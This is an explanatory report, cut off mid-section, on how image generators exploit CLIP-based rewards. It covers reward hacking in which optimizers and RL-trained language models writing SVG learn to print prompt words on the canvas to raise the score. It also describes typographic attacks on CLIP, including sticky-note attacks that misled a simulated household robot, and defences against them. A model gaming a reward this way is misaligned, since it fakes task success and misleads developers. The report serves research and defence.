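# How image generators exploit CLIP-based rewards: written words, adversarial image features and wrong compositions

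## What is CLIP, and how does its score become a reward?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One processes text, the other processes images, and together they score how well a picture matches a description. CLIP accepts any short text, unlike earlier image classifiers, which chose from a fixed list of categories.

Developers of image generators soon began using CLIP's score as a reward. A generator here means any system that makes a picture, such as a search over pixels, a diffusion model, or a language model that writes drawing code. Developers need a signal of whether the picture fits the request, and human judges are slow and expensive. CLIP is fast and free, so developers tune generators to raise its score, or the score from one of the models derived from it, but that score can rise without the picture getting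 better.

### Two encoders and one number

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's design. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. In the widely used version ViT-B/32, the image encoder cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The text encoder handles at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) and also outputs 512 numbers, so the two embeddings can be compared.

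CLIP compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which scales both to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The two encoders share no information before this last step. Each has to compress a whole scene or sentence into one vector, which represents some information poorly. For example, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that word order has little effect on the comparison.

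### What the training asks for

OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web to train CLIP. Its researchers first tried training a network to predict each caption's words, but this was slow. They switched to matching whole captions to images, which was easier and much more efficient. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, the model is trained to match each image with its caption.

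Write x for a scaled image embedding, y for a scaled text embedding and t for a multiplier, the inverse of what the field calls the temperature. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term trains CLIP to pick out the right caption for each image, and the second trains it to pick out the right image for each caption, so the loss is called symmetric. The example below uses a batch of three image-caption pairs, with invented cosines of realistic size.

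| | "a sailboat" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a dog on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the sailboat | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Photo of the cat | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With t = 100, the dog photo's cosines become 16, 27 and 28. Raising e to each of these and dividing by the sum gives the dog caption a probability of 0.73, the cat caption 0.27 and the sailboat caption almost zero. The dog photo's loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The cat photo's own caption gets 0.95, a loss of 0.05, and the sailboat photo's loss is almost zero, so the average over the photos is 0.121. Down the columns, the right photo gets a probability of 0.88 for both the cat and dog captions, and the average loss over all three captions is 0.085. The overall loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.103. Random guessing would give a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

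The loss depends heavily on the multiplier t. Radford and colleagues let training adjust t, starting at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07) and capping it at 100. At the starting value, the same nine cosines give a loss of 0.50. A gap of only 0.01 between two cosines gives odds of nearly three to one when t is at the cap.

The sailboat's cosine is only 0.30, yet it adds nothing to the loss because no other caption in the batch comes close, so training does not push that cosine towards 1. Real batches held 32,768 pairs, which made matching much harder than in this table, but each image was still compared only with the captions that happened to be in its batch. The loss also does not depend on how the model found the match. If the word "sailboat" appears on the hull, reading it works as well as recognizing the boat. Typographic attacks exploit this by using written words to override the objects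 shown.

SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google DeepMind, changes only the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces the comparison within the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each cell of the table on whether the image and caption match. For the three-pair batch, the correct answer is yes for three cells and no for the other six. The model's probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−(t·cos + b)), where b is a learned offset that starts at −10 because most pairings are wrong. This loss makes training more efficient and works better with small batches. The output is still one cosine between two separately computed vectors, so this report counts SigLIP as a CLIP-type model.

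### What counts as a high score

The CLIP score of an image and a text is the cosine between their embeddings. CLIPScore, in one word, is a specific rescaling of it that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed for grading image captions:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

The CLIPScore paper reports cosines that were never negative and generally fell between about 0 and 0.4, so the metric multiplies them by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1, which doesn't change any ranking. On one standard set of expert ratings, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the human judges was 51.2 (out of 100), against 50.1 for the best earlier metric, which also needed human-written captions for comparison. When one noun in a caption was replaced with a plausible wrong one, CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time.

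However, these tests kept the photographs fixed and varied the captions. Optimizing a generator changes the images while the text stays fixed, and those images can end up unlike any real photograph.

Raw cosine values are lower than newcomers expect. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) tested ViT-B/32 on CIFAR100, a set of small labelled photos, and reports an average cosine of 0.26 for images with their correct labels and 0.20 over all pairings. The correct label's median lead over the highest-scoring wrong label was 0.005. Ordinary captioned photos score somewhat higher. *Modest-Align* (2025) found that matching pairs in four common datasets clustered around 0.30. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) scored generated pictures of hazards on highway construction sites and reports a mean of 0.178 over 22,200 mismatched pairs, and about 0.24 for matched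 pairs. All the pictures cover one narrow subject, which brings the matched and mismatched scores closer together.

Part of the reason is the modality gap, which means that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Even a perfect caption's embedding is therefore at a wide angle to its picture's. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.20 is about 78. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found the gap in every pretrained CLIP variant it examined, including those best at matching images to captions.

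CLIP scores also vary from model to model. The makers of DataComp, a large training set, kept the top-scoring 30% of their web data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the cut-off was 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. Papers also use different scales. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some report values near 0.75 and others near 0.3 for the same result, because only some multiply the score by 2.5.

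The useful range for optimization is thus about 0.1 wide and near the low end of the scale. An unmanipulated photograph that matches its text well scores 0.3, but the formula allows an optimizer to push the score higher.

### Three ways to push the score up

The most direct way to raise the score is to follow its gradient. For each of the 150,528 numbers that make up a 224 by 224 colour image, the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the score. The optimizer adjusts all the numbers slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a generator made the image, the optimizer can also carry the gradient back through the generator to adjust its input code or weights. VQGAN+CLIP, an early system popular with artists, adjusted its input code this way. The method requires access to the scorer's weights, and every step from the generator to the score must be differentiable.

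Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, to draw by writing SVG, a code format for vector graphics. No gradient can pass through the discrete code, so they rendered each program and computed a reward from the caption and the finished image:

r = ½ (cos + 1)

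Code that failed to render got a reward of 0. Because of the rescaling, a drawing with a cosine of 0 still got 0.5, so any picture scored higher than broken code.

Among valid drawings, the rescaling cancels out because the training method, GRPO, standardizes the rewards. It samples a group of programs for each caption, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four drawings have cosines of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30. Their rewards are nearly equal, at 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.65, but after standardizing they become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The model then shifts towards the code that produced the last drawing and away from the code that produced the first two. Small differences in cosine can therefore produce training signals as strong as those from large differences, whatever caused them.

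The third method, best-of-N sampling, generates many images and keeps the one with the highest score. It applies much less optimization pressure because it leaves the generator unchanged and can only select from images the generator could already produce. Chen and colleagues estimated roughly how many samples per caption an early checkpoint, after 30 training steps, would need to match later checkpoints. Extending their fitted curves gave between a million and a hundred million. Even if this extrapolation is too high by a factor of a hundred, the early checkpoint would still need at least ten thousand samples per caption.

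### Scores trained on human choices

CLIP learned to match images with web captions, but people want more from an image than a match to the prompt, so several groups retrained CLIP on human choices between images. In *Human Preference Score*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where users picked their favourite among several images for one prompt. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to give the chosen image a higher cosine similarity with the prompt than the rejected ones. The resulting score, HPS, is 100 times the cosine similarity.

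PickScore works in much the same way but was trained on more data. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that showed users two images per prompt, then trained PickScore on 583,747 of the resulting comparisons. The model multiplies each image's cosine similarity with the prompt by CLIP's learned multiplier to get scores s₁ and s₂, and predicts that the user prefers the first image with probability e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂). Training moves this prediction towards the user's actual choice. PickScore's predictions matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the CLIP model it started from and 68.0% for human experts. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore and plain CLIP to pick the best of 100 images per prompt, human raters preferred PickScore's choice in 71.3% of cases. They also noticed that PickScore sometimes chooses the prettier image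 over the one more faithful to the prompt.

PickScore and HPS v2 are still built like CLIP, with two encoders and a cosine, and both were only lightly retrained. PickScore took 4,000 steps and less than an hour on eight GPUs. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPS v2 on 645,090 comparisons but updated only the later layers of each encoder. Both models start from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP is not fully independent of OpenAI's CLIP, which was used to filter LAION-2B, a main training set for OpenCLIP models, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out.

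Human choices can correct a weakness only if it shows up in the images people compare. The HPS v2 training images came from four ordinary generators plus real photographs. Images from VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream, two systems that optimize a CLIP score directly, appear only in the test set, 400 from each. CLIP's blind spots therefore probably persist in these scores, though only experiments can show to what extent.

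### Reward hacking

A CLIP-based reward is one computed from a CLIP score or from the score of a descendant such as PickScore. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A rising score doesn't prove that reward hacking has occurred. In the SVG experiment, the average CLIP score rose from 0.184 to 0.272, and the drawings also improved, with a separate model answering 60% of questions about them correctly, up from 33%.

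In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues gave zero reward to any code that used SVG's text commands, because a program can get a high reward by printing the caption on the canvas. To tell improvement from reward hacking, researchers need a second measure that they did not optimize for, ideally a person's judgment of the picture.

Generators can exploit CLIP-based rewards in three ways. They can write the prompt's words into the image, because CLIP responds to legible text. They can produce adversarial features, which are patterns that raise the score but have no corresponding meaning to a person. They can also show the right objects with the wrong colours or in the wrong relations, which lowers the score little or not at all.

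## Why does CLIP mistake a written word for the thing it names?

CLIP learned to read as a by-product of matching pictures to captions, so a word written in an image raises the image's match score for that word much as the object itself would. OpenAI researchers found the resulting errors within about two months of CLIP's release and described them in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). When they put a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple that CLIP had classified correctly, CLIP classified it as an iPod "with near certainty", in the words of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research.

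To classify an image with CLIP, a researcher writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of an iPod", and picks the category whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The error means the image's embedding was closer to the iPod caption's embedding than to the apple caption's. OpenAI's researchers named this trick, which requires only pen and paper, a typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested testing such attacks. Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked, both with captions and with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features.

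### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh and colleagues looked for the cause inside RN50x4, a CLIP model with an older, convolutional image encoder. Each neuron in the encoder outputs a number. To learn what raises that number, they searched a dataset for the images that produced the highest values, and used gradients to adjust an input image's pixels so that the value increased.

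Many neurons in CLIP's last layers respond to a concept in several forms, and Goh and colleagues called these multimodal neurons. OpenAI's announcement describes one that responds to a photo of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, the "positivity" neuron, responds to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

Neuron 1330, the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues covered a picture of a dog with dollar signs, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The attack didn't require writing "piggy bank" on the picture. The dollar signs activated the same neuron that a piggy bank would, so later computation had little information to distinguish the two.

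Individual neurons explain only part of the mistake. CLIP can often recognize that a photo comes from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, so some concepts must be spread over many neurons. The multimodal neurons also show where words and objects have already merged, but not why training merged them or how the text signal reached those neurons.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

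Reading the words in an image can greatly lower CLIP's training loss. In the three-pair example from the previous section, the dog photo had a loss of 0.31. Suppose the word "dog" appears on the dog's collar, and reading it raises the photo's cosine similarity with the right caption from 0.28 to 0.31. The right caption's probability then rises from 0.73 to 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.02. Reading is especially useful when a batch contains several similar pictures, such as book covers, whose captions differ mainly in the title.

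This only works if captions repeat words from their pictures. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Yiqi Lin and colleagues measured how often they do by running text-recognition software over nearly two billion images from LAION-2B. They found text in 54.6% of the images. Of the images with text, 61% shared at least one word with their caption. On average, 28% of the caption's words appeared in such an image, or 56% when the count allowed for misread letters.

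OpenAI did not train CLIP on LAION-2B, and LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to remove image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28, which probably favoured captions that repeat words in the image. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, a smaller collection built without CLIP. There, 37% of images contained text, and 6% of all caption words appeared exactly in the picture, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. So web captions repeat visible text even without CLIP's selection, though probably less often.

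Lin and colleagues measured how much the text in images contributes to their CLIP scores by painting over it and scoring the images again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Images with text had a mean score of 0.336. Painting over all the text lowered the mean to 0.297, while painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. The text itself therefore added about 0.03 to the mean score, and the useful range of scores is only about 0.1 wide. Some images scored higher without their text, for example when it was a watermark unrelated to the caption.

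Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on different selections of LAION-2B, including a random sample, a set of images without detected text, and a set containing only images with text. They also trained BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures, on each selection. ImageNet is a standard test of object recognition. VQAv2 contains questions about ordinary photos, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading.

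| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (CLIP, 12 million pairs) | VQAv2 accuracy (BLIP, 3 million pairs) | TextVQA accuracy (BLIP, 3 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 71.1% | 15.4% |
| Without text | 40.9% | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| Only with text | 12.9% | 68.9% | 19.1% |

Training on images that contain text made CLIP worse at recognizing objects, mostly because the captions repeated that text. In a further test with 3 million image-caption pairs, every image contained text. CLIP reached 19.3% on ImageNet when none of the caption words appeared in the image, close to the 20.4% from a random sample, but only 1.2% when all of them did. If a model can match images to captions by reading, the matching task does little to teach it what objects look like.

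Removing the images with text also made the model worse at tasks that depend on reading. The drop on TextVQA looks small, but on TextCaps, a set of photos whose captions mention the writing in them, the BLIP model trained without images of text ranked the right photo first for only 31.8% of captions. The model trained on a random sample did so for 56.3%, and the one trained only on images with text for 70.1%. A scorer trained without images of text would therefore be worse at scoring images for a prompt that asks for a sign with particular words.

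Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on about 107 million pairs after removing every image with detected text. They then tested it on pictures of a single word on a blank background. The mean cosine similarity between each picture and its word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. The new model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. But OpenAI's CLIP had about four times as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between them is due to removing text.

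A bare word on a plain background scored 0.317, while LAION images without any text averaged 0.322 with their own captions on the same model. If the score were used as a reward, an image of a bare word would therefore earn almost as much as a real photograph.

### The attention heads that carry the text

Most current CLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder. The encoder keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one extra vector, the class token, whose final state becomes the image embedding. Attention heads move information from the patches to the class token. Each head assigns every patch a weight and adds the weighted sum of their contributions to the class token.

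In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) identified the attention heads that bring in written words. They pasted wrong category names onto images from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. After each layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe's accuracy stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in all five models they tested.

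To find the heads responsible, they took 10,000 photos with little writing in them and added text along the bottom edge. For each head they computed a typographic attention score:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{text}} a_p(x)}{\sum_{p} a_p(x)}$$

Here a_p(x) is the weight that the head gives to patch p of photo x when it updates the class token. Each photo contributes the share of the head's attention that falls on the text. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. They were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's steep rise began just after them.

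A head that always attends to the bottom of a picture could in principle get a high score, so Hufe and colleagues tested the top-scoring head in ViT-B on images with text in random places. It still attended more to the patches when text was present. It also did so for some of the original photos, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

Next they chose which heads to switch off, starting with the highest-scoring one. They set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change only if accuracy on attacked images rose. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The table gives the results on ImageNet-100, along with those of a simpler defence that finds the text with OCR and blurs it.

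| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy without an attack, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Under attack, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
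| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. In a separate test, Hufe and colleagues left the heads on but varied how much of their attention went to the patches. The more attention the patches received, the more often CLIP classified the image as the pasted word. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these heads cause the error.

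The models also lost much of their ability to read. Given a picture of a word and a short list of options, ViT-B picked the right word 25.0% of the time, down from 55.5%. Blurring gave better protection at every model size, though it requires running OCR on each image.

Hufe and colleagues also did not test Dyslexify against attacks designed to get around it, reasoning that typographic attacks are not differentiable and so can't be optimized against the defence. But reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the image. A generator trained with a dyslexic CLIP as its reward could search for lettering that still fools it, and tests on fixed images don't measure how much lettering would.

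Later work supports the main finding but not the exact list of heads. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reran Dyslexify with far less data for choosing the heads and got broadly similar protection on average. They also tried a different search, which covers only the last fifth of the layers and considers what a head passes on as well as where it attends. On 180 photos of objects with sticky notes, published by Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues, average accuracy was 78.7% with the new search and 67.6% with the rerun of Dyslexify.

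The top-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12. Liu and colleagues did not search that layer, yet their version protected ViT-B slightly better. Text therefore probably reaches the embedding through several heads, and different selections of heads can each block much of it.

In November 2026, the same group published a third method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They criticize Dyslexify for relying on attention weights without checking what the attended patches encode. Their adaptive variant suppresses a text-reading head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This barely affects pictures without writing, but a picture with requested writing could still trigger the suppression.

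### How widespread the weakness is now

The broadest test is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,162 photos of everyday objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". An encoder is correct if the photo has a higher cosine similarity to the object's name than to the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. Compared with control photos in which the writing was covered with the note's colour, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average across 99 CLIP-type encoders. Larger notes lowered it more.

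Scores vary widely around the average. In the full results of the preprint *SCAM* (2025), OpenAI's nine original models score between 32% and 61%. The model that Goh and colleagues studied scores 98.2% with the writing covered and 32.9% with it visible, so it labels about two photos in three with the written word instead of the object. OpenCLIP vision transformers trained on LAION-2B mostly score between 62% and 75%. Models from the original SigLIP family score between 81% and 90%.

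SigLIP's advantage can't be credited to its loss alone, because Google also trained it on different data. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP-type and CLIP-type models fine-tuned on the same captions, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 75.8% and 69.0%. Training data had a bigger effect. One architecture, ViT-B/16, scored 88.7% after training on an unfiltered web collection and 71.2% after training on the part of it that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly. With the writing covered, both versions were right about 98% of the time or more. This supports the parrot-caption explanation and means that developers who filter data with CLIP pass the weakness on to the next model.

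A high SCAM score can also mean that a model can't recognize written words. One ViT-B/32 trained on a medium-sized collection scored 90.8% with the writing visible and 89.2% with it covered. It was robust to the writing but weaker at recognition overall.

The 99 encoders don't include SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP, so the results for the first SigLIP are at best a guide to how SigLIP 2 would perform. The 2026 tests concern older designs. In Liu and colleagues' July paper, five OpenCLIP models chose from a full list of categories rather than just two and still picked the written word for 31% to 53% of the attacked images, depending on the model and dataset.

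In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers in the simulated home of a household robot. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 test runs (67.8%), and in some of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. They had modified the robot so that CLIP could overrule its usual object detector, which doesn't respond to text in this way, so the figure applies to robots that rely on CLIP and not to household robots in general. They describe a complete fix for CLIP and successors such as SigLIP as an open problem.

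### Would better captions solve the problem?

Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, disputed in 2021 that CLIP had made an elementary mistake about the apple. CLIP had to choose one category name, and no option described an apple with a note on it. Shah argued that the embedding might well represent both the apple and the note, and that the format of the test hid this. A reader, Gwern Branwen, replied with demonstrations in which better-worded captions significantly reduced the errors. Shah accepted these as evidence that CLIP does register an apple with a piece of paper on it.

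Later results fit this view. In Dyslexify, the object probe kept improving through the layers, even as the word probe improved sharply. On SCAM, OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 scores 33.9% when it picks the label by cosine similarity, while LLaVA 34B, a chatbot built on the same image encoder, scores 84.9% on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the encoder still represents the object, but LLaVA uses the separate patch vectors, so the single embedding may hold less information about it.

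CLIP makes this mistake partly because it computes the image embedding before any question is asked, so one vector has to represent both the object and the text written on it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction along with the picture and can embed either the object or the text, depending on the instruction.

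Whether CLIP detects the apple makes little difference to a reward, however. Suppose the labelled apple has a cosine of 0.33 with "an apple with a note that says iPod", 0.29 with "an iPod" and 0.25 with "an apple" (invented numbers). Adding the first caption to the list fixes the classification because that caption has the highest cosine, but the cosine with "an iPod" is still 0.29. A reward has no competing captions, so if a generator is asked for an iPod, its reward depends only on the cosine with "an iPod". It therefore gets a higher reward for the labelled apple than it would for a bare one.

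Ordinary changes in wording don't remove the effect either. SCAM averages each name over 32 phrasings, such as "a bright photo of a" and "a drawing of a", and the errors remain. None of these phrasings mentions a note, so SCAM doesn't test the descriptive captions that Branwen had in mind. The attacks also worked on Voss's linear probes, which used no captions.

The researcher Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, the Alignment Newsletter reports. This test comes closest to a generator's situation because the writing matched the picture. A generator that draws a deer badly can raise its CLIP score by writing "deer" next to it.

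## When does optimizing a CLIP score make a generator write out its prompt?

A generator is most likely to write words from its prompt into a picture when it can easily produce legible text and the scene itself is hard to draw. Optimizers began writing prompt words into pictures within months of CLIP's release. Image-search programs from 2021 produced pictures with rough letters in them, and by 2025 a language model being trained to write drawing code had learned to print its whole prompt with a single command.

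### Images that spell out their prompts

VQGAN+CLIP combines two existing networks without further training, as Crowson, Biderman and colleagues explain in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022). VQGAN turns a grid of codes into a picture. For each prompt, the program starts from a random grid and follows the CLIP score's gradient to grids that score higher.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) noticed in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that images optimized for a CLIP score tend to spell out the prompt. The images for "peas" and "police" showed both the concept and letters from the word. They wanted to know whether CLIP's ability to read words can be separated from its ability to recognize objects. If so, a researcher can remove the reading ability from the score and see whether the letters disappear.

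Their first test used only CLIP's image encoder to match photos with images of category names written on a white background. The closest match was the right name for 15.6% of photos in Places365, a set of scenes in 365 categories, and for 10.6% in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Random guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time. Ordinary CLIP classification, which uses the text encoder for the names, was right for 37.3% of photos in Places365 and 56.7% in ImageNet. The image encoder therefore places a written word somewhat near pictures of the thing it names.

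In the second test, Materzyńska and colleagues examined whether CLIP can recognize written text that isn't a real word. They rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as images. CLIP had to match each image with its string, or each string with its image, out of 20,000 options.

| | Right string for an image | Right image for a string |
|---|---|---|
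| English words | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Nonsense strings | 61.8% | 79.2% |

CLIP had probably never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it must have responded to the letters themselves. The score can therefore reward a generator for correctly spelling almost any short prompt, even one that names nothing.

### Taking the reading out of the score

To separate the two abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues trained projections. A projection multiplies the 512 numbers of an embedding by a matrix W, which keeps some of the information and discards the rest. For an image embedding x and a text embedding y, the new score is

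$$\cos(Wx,\; Wy)$$

Each training example contained an ImageNet photo, its category name, a random word or nonsense string, an image of that string, and a copy of the photo with the string pasted on. The "learn to spell" projection brings together items with the same writing, such as the pasted-on photo and the image of the string, and pushes apart items that share only the object. The "forget to spell" projection does the reverse. A penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, keeps the projection matrix W close to orthogonal, so that it selects and rotates directions in the embedding without stretching them. CLIP's weights stay fixed.

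| | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the embedding | 512 | 64 | 256 |
| Names the object in a photo | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Names the object with a string pasted on | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Reads an English word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Reads a nonsense string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The "learn to spell" projection recognizes written words better than CLIP does, with an eighth as many dimensions, but it can barely recognize objects. The "forget to spell" projection removes most of CLIP's ability to recognize written words, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary photos by six percentage points.

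Materzyńska and colleagues then ran VQGAN+CLIP with plain CLIP and each of the two projections as the score. For each score, they generated 1,000 images from English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings. They ran OCR software on the images and counted a detection if the software found a word that covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

The "learn to spell" score produced 25.43% more detections than plain CLIP and 54.92% more than "forget to spell", whose detection rate was close to zero. If these gaps are percentage points, plain CLIP produced a detection in about 30% of images and "learn to spell" in about 55%.

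The two shared letters that the detection rule requires can occur by chance, especially in a long word, and the size requirement excludes small writing. The "forget to spell" images still contained text-like textures, which looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet, but the rule almost never counted them. Chance matches therefore can't explain most of the detections under plain CLIP. Since VQGAN was the same in all three conditions, the experiment is strong evidence that CLIP's ability to recognize written words causes the lettering.

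A low text detection rate is a good result only if the images still show what the prompts describe. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained a "forget to spell" projection without the orthogonality penalty, every image collapsed into the same pattern on a red background. With the penalty, the images still showed the concepts in the prompts. Some prompt words and individual letters also still appeared, so the projection reduced the writing but did not eliminate it.

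They also tested the projection on their 180 sticky-note photos, which show 20 kinds of object with eight misleading labels. CLIP identified the true object in 49.4% of the photos, compared with 77.2% for the "forget to spell" version. The projection's effect therefore carried over to photos of real labels, although it was trained only on computer-rendered text. "Learn to spell" also carried over to real writing. On cropped photos of words, a 128-number version picked the right word out of 1,000 in 67.7% of cases, compared with 69.4% for CLIP.

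### Why nonsense prompts produce more writing

Plain VQGAN+CLIP was more likely to produce text for a nonsense string than for an English word. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that this is because a nonsense string has no visual meaning. For "peas", the search can raise the score by making green spheres, forming the letters p-e-a-s, or both. For "vfnpcd", one of their nonsense prompts, there is no object to draw, but CLIP can still match the string to its spelling, so forming letters is the most obvious way to raise the score. They give the same explanation for why detection rates differed less between the three scores on nonsense prompts than on English words.

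Comparing English prompts with nonsense doesn't fully isolate visual meaning, because the English prompts included "economics", "equal" and "formal", which are also hard to picture. If prompts that are harder to depict lead to more writing, these words should produce more of it than "wing" or "drawing". A count for each prompt would test this. The prompts were also single words, so the search had only a few letters to form. Writing out a ten-word scene description would be much harder.

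### Drawing letters without a text command

A generator does not need a built-in way to produce text in order to write out its prompt. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a generator that builds pictures from coloured curves and has no fonts or command for writing. In a typical run, the generator starts with 256 random curves and takes 250 gradient steps, adjusting the curves' positions, thickness and colours to raise the CLIP score.

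CLIPDraw produced words anyway. Its drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in the top-right corner, and its drawing for "Third Eye" had both words scattered through the picture. The drawing for "Hashtag" contained many copies of the word. For the prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by something resembling "CLIPDRAW".

At every step, CLIPDraw scores several copies of the drawing, each with a random crop and change of perspective. Frans and colleagues added these distortions to prevent drawings that score well but look like nonsense to people. The distortions don't stop CLIPDraw from writing words, because a large word is still legible when the picture is slightly tilted or cropped.

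Frans and colleagues then tried a negative prompt, which is a text that the picture should not match. For "Hashtag", the search maximized

cos(image, "Hashtag") − 0.3 × cos(image, "Words and text")

The new drawing contained fewer words and showed a set of faces like those on social media. But negative prompts often had almost no effect, and "Hashtag" was an example chosen to illustrate the method. The paper shows that CLIP's gradient can turn loose curves into letters, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

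### Printing the whole prompt

Writing out the prompt is much easier for a language model that draws in SVG. It can put the prompt on the canvas with one line of code, because SVG has a text element that displays any string in a ready-made font and language models can copy strings easily.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, found their model writing out its prompt. Their method, RLRF, renders the model's code and rewards the model based on the resulting image. For the text-to-SVG task, they trained Qwen3-8B, a language model that can't take images as input, on captions from a photo collection and an icon collection. They gave it no example drawings for these captions. At each of 1,000 training steps, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 32 captions, or about half a million programs in total.

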